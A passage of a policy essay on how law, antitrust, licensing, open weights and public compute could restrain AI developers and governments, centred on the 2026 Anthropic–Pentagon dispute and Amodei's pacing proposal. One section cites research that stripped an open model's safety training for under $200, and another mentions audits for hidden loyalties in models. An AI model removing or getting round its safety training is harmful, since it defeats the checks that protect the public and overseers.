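A law against a use helps suppliers that want to refuse it. After the attacks of September 2001, the NSA asked telephone companies for their customers' call records without a court order. USA Today reported in 2006 that Qwest declined because its lawyers doubted this was legal. A company that can cite the law doesn't have to defend a policy of its own. The Pentagon says it wants only lawful uses, so it would also find it much harder to call a developer a supply chain risk for training its model to refuse uses that Congress had banned. Congress weakened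 this effect in 2008 by shielding the telephone companies from lawsuits over their cooperation, which gave the next company to receive such a request reason to think that helping was safer than refusing.

### Duties to serve the public

Limits on officials do not help a hospital or newspaper that a developer has cut off. The older legal tradition of requiring certain private businesses to serve everyone is more useful to them.

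In the early 1870s, nine firms controlled the fourteen large grain warehouses in Chicago and agreed on their prices. Grain from much of the Midwest had to pass through them on its way east. Illinois capped their charges, and the Supreme Court upheld the cap in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). The Court held that owners whose property is "affected with a public interest", a phrase from the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale, must accept public control of it. In 1934 the Court stopped trying to define this category and let states regulate prices in almost any industry, as long as they had a reasonable purpose. The Takings Clause still forbids rates so low that they amount to confiscation.

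Congress could therefore probably cap what cloud companies charge to rent chips. Like the Chicago warehouses, data centers are expensive, have limited room, and stand between many producers and their customers. But nobody has shown that cloud companies agree on their prices, and a cap set too low would discourage them from building the capacity that developers lack.

Common carriage goes further than price control, because a common carrier, such as a railroad or telephone company, must serve everyone who will pay, on reasonable terms and without unjust discrimination. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed such nondiscrimination rules for AI. The rules would be easier to defend in court for compute than for models, because a developer might claim that its choices about a model's answers are protected speech, while renting out chips expresses nothing.

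A duty to serve everyone could also weaken developers' ability to restrain the state. If developers were common carriers and the government counted as an ordinary customer, Anthropic might have had no right to turn the Pentagon away. That would depend on how Congress defined discrimination. A ban on mass surveillance that applied to every customer might count as a reasonable term, much as an airline may refuse to carry explosives for anyone, but a term written for one department probably would not. Congress could avoid the problem by limiting the duty to private customers.

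A duty of access would also have to be in a statute, because companies can wait out a duty that depends on which party runs an agency. The Federal Communications Commission treated internet providers as common carriers in 2015, stopped in 2017 and started again in 2024. In January 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission had no power to do so.

### Antitrust law and the right to leave

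If no new statute is passed, a developer that a cloud company refuses to serve might turn to antitrust law. Otter Tail Power sold electricity in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some of these towns tried to set up their own utilities, the company refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry other producers' power over its lines. In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held 4–3 that the company had illegally used its monopoly to keep out competitors.

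Lower courts built the essential facilities doctrine on cases like this. Under the usual version, from a 1983 appeals court ruling against AT&T, a competitor must prove four things:

1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. The competitor can't reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has refused to let the competitor use it.
4. Sharing it is feasible.

A developer demanding access to compute would probably fail at the first step, which is to show that the owner is a monopolist. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and American courts usually expect a monopolist to have well over half of its market. A start-up that demanded a rival's weights would have the same problem, because several companies have comparable models.

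*Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) made such claims harder to win. A customer of AT&T complained that Verizon was mishandling rivals' orders for access to its local telephone network to keep its own customers. The Supreme Court ruled for Verizon. It pointed out that it had never recognized the essential facilities doctrine, and warned that forced sharing can discourage investment and make judges act as central planners. It distinguished *Otter Tail* partly because that company already sold other customers the service it refused to provide to the towns. This distinction helps a developer that wants to rent chips, which cloud companies already rent to the public, much more than one that wants weights nobody has ever offered for sale.

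*Trinko* also discourages antitrust claims where a regulator can already order access. A weak access statute might therefore leave developers worse off than no statute at all, if judges treated it as a reason to reject their antitrust claims.

A government can instead make it cheaper for customers to leave. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to remove obstacles to switching and, from January 2027, bans them from charging for it. In the earlier example, a model's owner could make a law firm's terms $3,000 a month worse before the firm left. If the rules cut the firm's switching costs from $2,000 to $500, that amount would fall to $1,500. Portability rules cannot remove the power that comes from having the better model.

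### Europe's powers and America's informal control

Licensing restrains owners by letting the state decide whether they may release a model at all. The European Union does not require a license, but its AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or order a recall. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was about $46 billion in mid-2026, the maximum would be about $1.4 billion.

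These powers mostly apply after a release, and a recall can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. Companies can also challenge the use of these powers in the EU's courts. The act doesn't cover AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it does little to restrain European governments in the field where the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon arose.

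The United States has controlled the release of AI models without a licensing law. While the export controls of June 2026 kept Anthropic's newest models off the market, the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to hold back its next one, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks.

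Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* compares the Anthropic episode to a government suddenly banning one company's drug after a few patients fall ill, in a country with no drug regulator. The company can't tell whether officials want it to fix one side effect, fix all of them or apologize. It was also unclear how serious the flaw in Fable's safeguards was. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, warns of a future in which an executive branch with little technical talent judges releases "on vibes." A developer whose releases are judged this way has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the president, whatever it thinks of his policies.

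The White House accord of September 29, 2026, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed, did not settle this. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord restrains only companies that choose to comply, and nobody can sue to enforce it. A signatory that publicly claimed to follow the accord while breaking it might face a case for deceiving consumers, but one that withdrew would not. As reported, the accord does not limit what the government may do to a company that stays in.

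### Amodei's proposal and the need for a process

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive asked for binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He gives what he calls an early outline of legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on AI improving itself, and pacing the frontier. Government agencies or third parties they license would do the testing. Under the last principle, the government could stop a company from training or releasing a model whose abilities had passed a set level "without corresponding improvements in safety and security," as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

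In June Amodei had asked for a government power to block or deter deployment, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New*. Extending that power to training is a large step, because an official who can stop a training run decides what an owner may do with its chips before there is a model to test. Amodei also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait.

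The procedure determines whether this would restrain owners without giving the government a political veto. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for enforcement "with teeth" but also warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power." American film censorship law offers one model. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that had to approve every film before its release, the Supreme Court held that the censor, not the exhibitor, must go to court and carry the burden of proof, that any ban before a court ruling must be brief, and that the court must decide promptly. Courts might not treat models as speech, but Congress could still adopt the same safeguards for a release gate. It could also require thresholds published in advance and written reasons for each refusal. Had such rules been in force in June, the Commerce Department would have had to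 identify and prove the danger.

A release gate can also be too weak. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examines a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI, the US government's AI testing center. CAISI couldn't block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline, so some models could be released without a full test. If developers submitted 30 models a year and the center could finish testing 12 in time, only 40% would get a full test. Google alone released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, 2026. Blocking every release until testing is finished would close this gap, but it would let an agency stop a company by working slowly.

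Companies may also satisfy only the letter of a rule. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He says that Anthropic already wrote one safety framework for a California law and has a separate policy that it actually follows. He adds that the major developers already test their models, so a testing rule changes little unless a bad result has consequences.

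### Whether licensing protects incumbents

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected to Amodei's essay within hours, Freedom Bunker reports. He argued that when rules apply only to frontier developers with large legal departments, those companies end up drafting the rules and shutting newcomers out. He also complained that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but not for aligning the officials who would control it.

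The first objection is that the fixed costs of compliance take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose testing, audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year. That is about 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $46 billion, and 10% for one that earns $200 million. Some evidence comes from another industry. After the EU began to enforce its data protection regulation in May 2018, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used. Within a week, the websites' use of suppliers for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. They mostly dropped smaller suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

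Amodei replied to the same criticism in August, saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget (Fortune, 2026). These exemptions answer the worry about small companies fairly well. They help less with a challenger just reaching the frontier, which would face the full cost of the rules just as it began to threaten the incumbents. A free public testing service would help by covering most of the fixed cost.

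Anthropic's lobbying gives critics better evidence than its essays do. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked draft bill that the company had shared privately with lawmakers. The bill would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting and let companies pay their own evaluators. Critics doubted that the government could meet the bill's conditions for blocking a model, and Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of the bill. In his November essay, Amodei said that federal law should mostly set minimum standards that states can add to, and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from liability. A licensing law that followed those principles would restrain Anthropic considerably more than the leaked bill.

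Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a self-regulatory body modeled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces federal law under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI version without such an agency overseeing it would leave the largest companies supervising themselves and their smaller rivals.

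### What published weights can and can't do

Owners who publish a model's weights give up their power to exclude others from using it, so no inspector has to enforce that limit. Once the weights are on thousands of machines, a government order could not do to the model what the June controls did to Fable, and the developer could not change which requests those copies refuse.

How much this protects people depends on how good the open models are. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In a more recent essay, from November, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. That comparison is less direct, but the strongest open-weight models now come mostly from Chinese companies, so the lag for open models is probably similar. Amodei gave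 no method for his figure, and companies can tune a model to score well on the public tests that such comparisons use. Even a year's lag matters little to someone who wants help with a contract, but it matters a great deal in a contest with an opponent who has the newest model.

Running a large open model also takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2025, has about a trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill 1,000 gigabytes, while an Nvidia H100 chip holds 80. Just loading the model therefore takes 13 chips, which in practice means two servers with eight each. Renting all 16 costs about $960 a day at $2.50 per chip-hour. A business can afford that, but most individuals have to use a smaller model or pay a company that runs the large one for many customers.

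Anyone with enough chips can sell access to an open model, whereas usually only the developer and a few partners can sell access to a closed one. Customers of an open model can therefore switch hosts without changing models. But open weights don't change who owns the chips. If the same few cloud companies own most of them, they can all refuse the same customer, or a government can press them to. Making a successor also takes vastly more compute than running an existing model, so people without chips depend on somebody's willingness to keep publishing new weights. Lovén (2026) similarly argues in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that without public compute, the power to audit an open model falls back to whoever owns the processors.

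### Public compute

Governments have started to give researchers computing time on publicly funded machines through the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC program. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* counts both as pooled public compute. The amounts are small by the standards of frontier developers. JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 chips comparable to the H100, or 1.4% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The EU also plans several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

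If the models on publicly owned computers stay closed, public compute mostly changes who controls access to them. When a public data center runs a commercial model under license, the developer still decides what the model refuses, and a public agency also decides who gets time on it. If the agency trains its own model and keeps the weights private, it makes both decisions. Lovén concludes that a public cooperative rationing access to closed models would make whoever runs the cooperative the gatekeeper.

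Public gatekeepers can be as political as private ones. In the spring of 2025 the National Science Foundation, which leads the American program, canceled more than a thousand research grants because they no longer fit its priorities. Many of them were on diversity or misinformation. Researchers who depend on the foundation for computing time could lose it in the same way. Fixed allocation rules, appeals and several independent providers would reduce that risk. Allocating part of the capacity by lottery would reduce it further, since officials can't favor anyone in a fair draw.

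Lovén suggests combining the two remedies by requiring publicly funded compute to produce open weights. Switzerland has tried this on a modest scale. In September 2025, two universities and the national supercomputing center published Apertus, a model with up to 70 billion weights, together with its code and documentation of its training data. They trained it on a publicly owned computer that can also train the next version, and nobody can withdraw Apertus from the people who have it. But the model was well behind the frontier at release, and closing that gap would take public spending on the scale of Anthropic's compute commitments.

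### The risk of a release nobody can reverse

Publication also removes a means of stopping misuse. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues stripped the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. Filtering training data is harder to undo. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data, and the model resisted up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of further training on the subject. It could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

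A rough calculation shows why irreversibility matters so much. Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous ability its testers missed, h the harm people would do with it each year, and T the number of years they can use it:

expected harm = p × h × T

This example uses invented figures of p = 5% and h = $10 billion. If a developer can withdraw a closed model after a month, the expected harm is about $42 million. If people keep using a published model for three years, it is $1.5 billion, 36 times as much. The chance of publishing a dangerous model falls to 1%, and the expected harm from publication to $300 million, if the developer first runs the model as a closed service for a year and this reveals four out of five dangerous abilities in time to stop publication.

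The example makes closed models look somewhat safer than they are, because a thief can steal weights and a developer may be slow to notice misuse. It also leaves out alternatives. Publishing a model adds little harm if an equally capable open model already exists. The harm also varies by field, since software companies can patch a flaw within days, while a vaccine takes months at best.

Publishing weights also helps governments, including bad ones. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool from Meta's Llama, although its license prohibited military use. A government that wants to analyze its citizens' messages doesn't need the newest model, and no one can deny it an open one. So published weights protect people against losing access to AI, but only laws on government use can protect them against a state that uses AI on them.

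Publishing models after a delay of some months seems better than publishing them immediately or never. People are protected mostly by having a good model that nobody can take away, and a year-old model can provide that. The danger comes mostly from new abilities that defenders haven't yet prepared for. The main drawback is that a delay preserves the frontier owners' exclusive access during the period when Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think it is most dangerous, so embedded evaluators and audits for hidden loyalties would matter most then.

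Someone would still have to decide which weights are too dangerous to publish even after a year. If a government agency decides, it could forbid the one kind of model the government can't switch off. A narrow test, such as whether the model gives serious help with making a pathogen, would leave the agency much less room for abuse than a limit on general capability, which would eventually cover every useful model.
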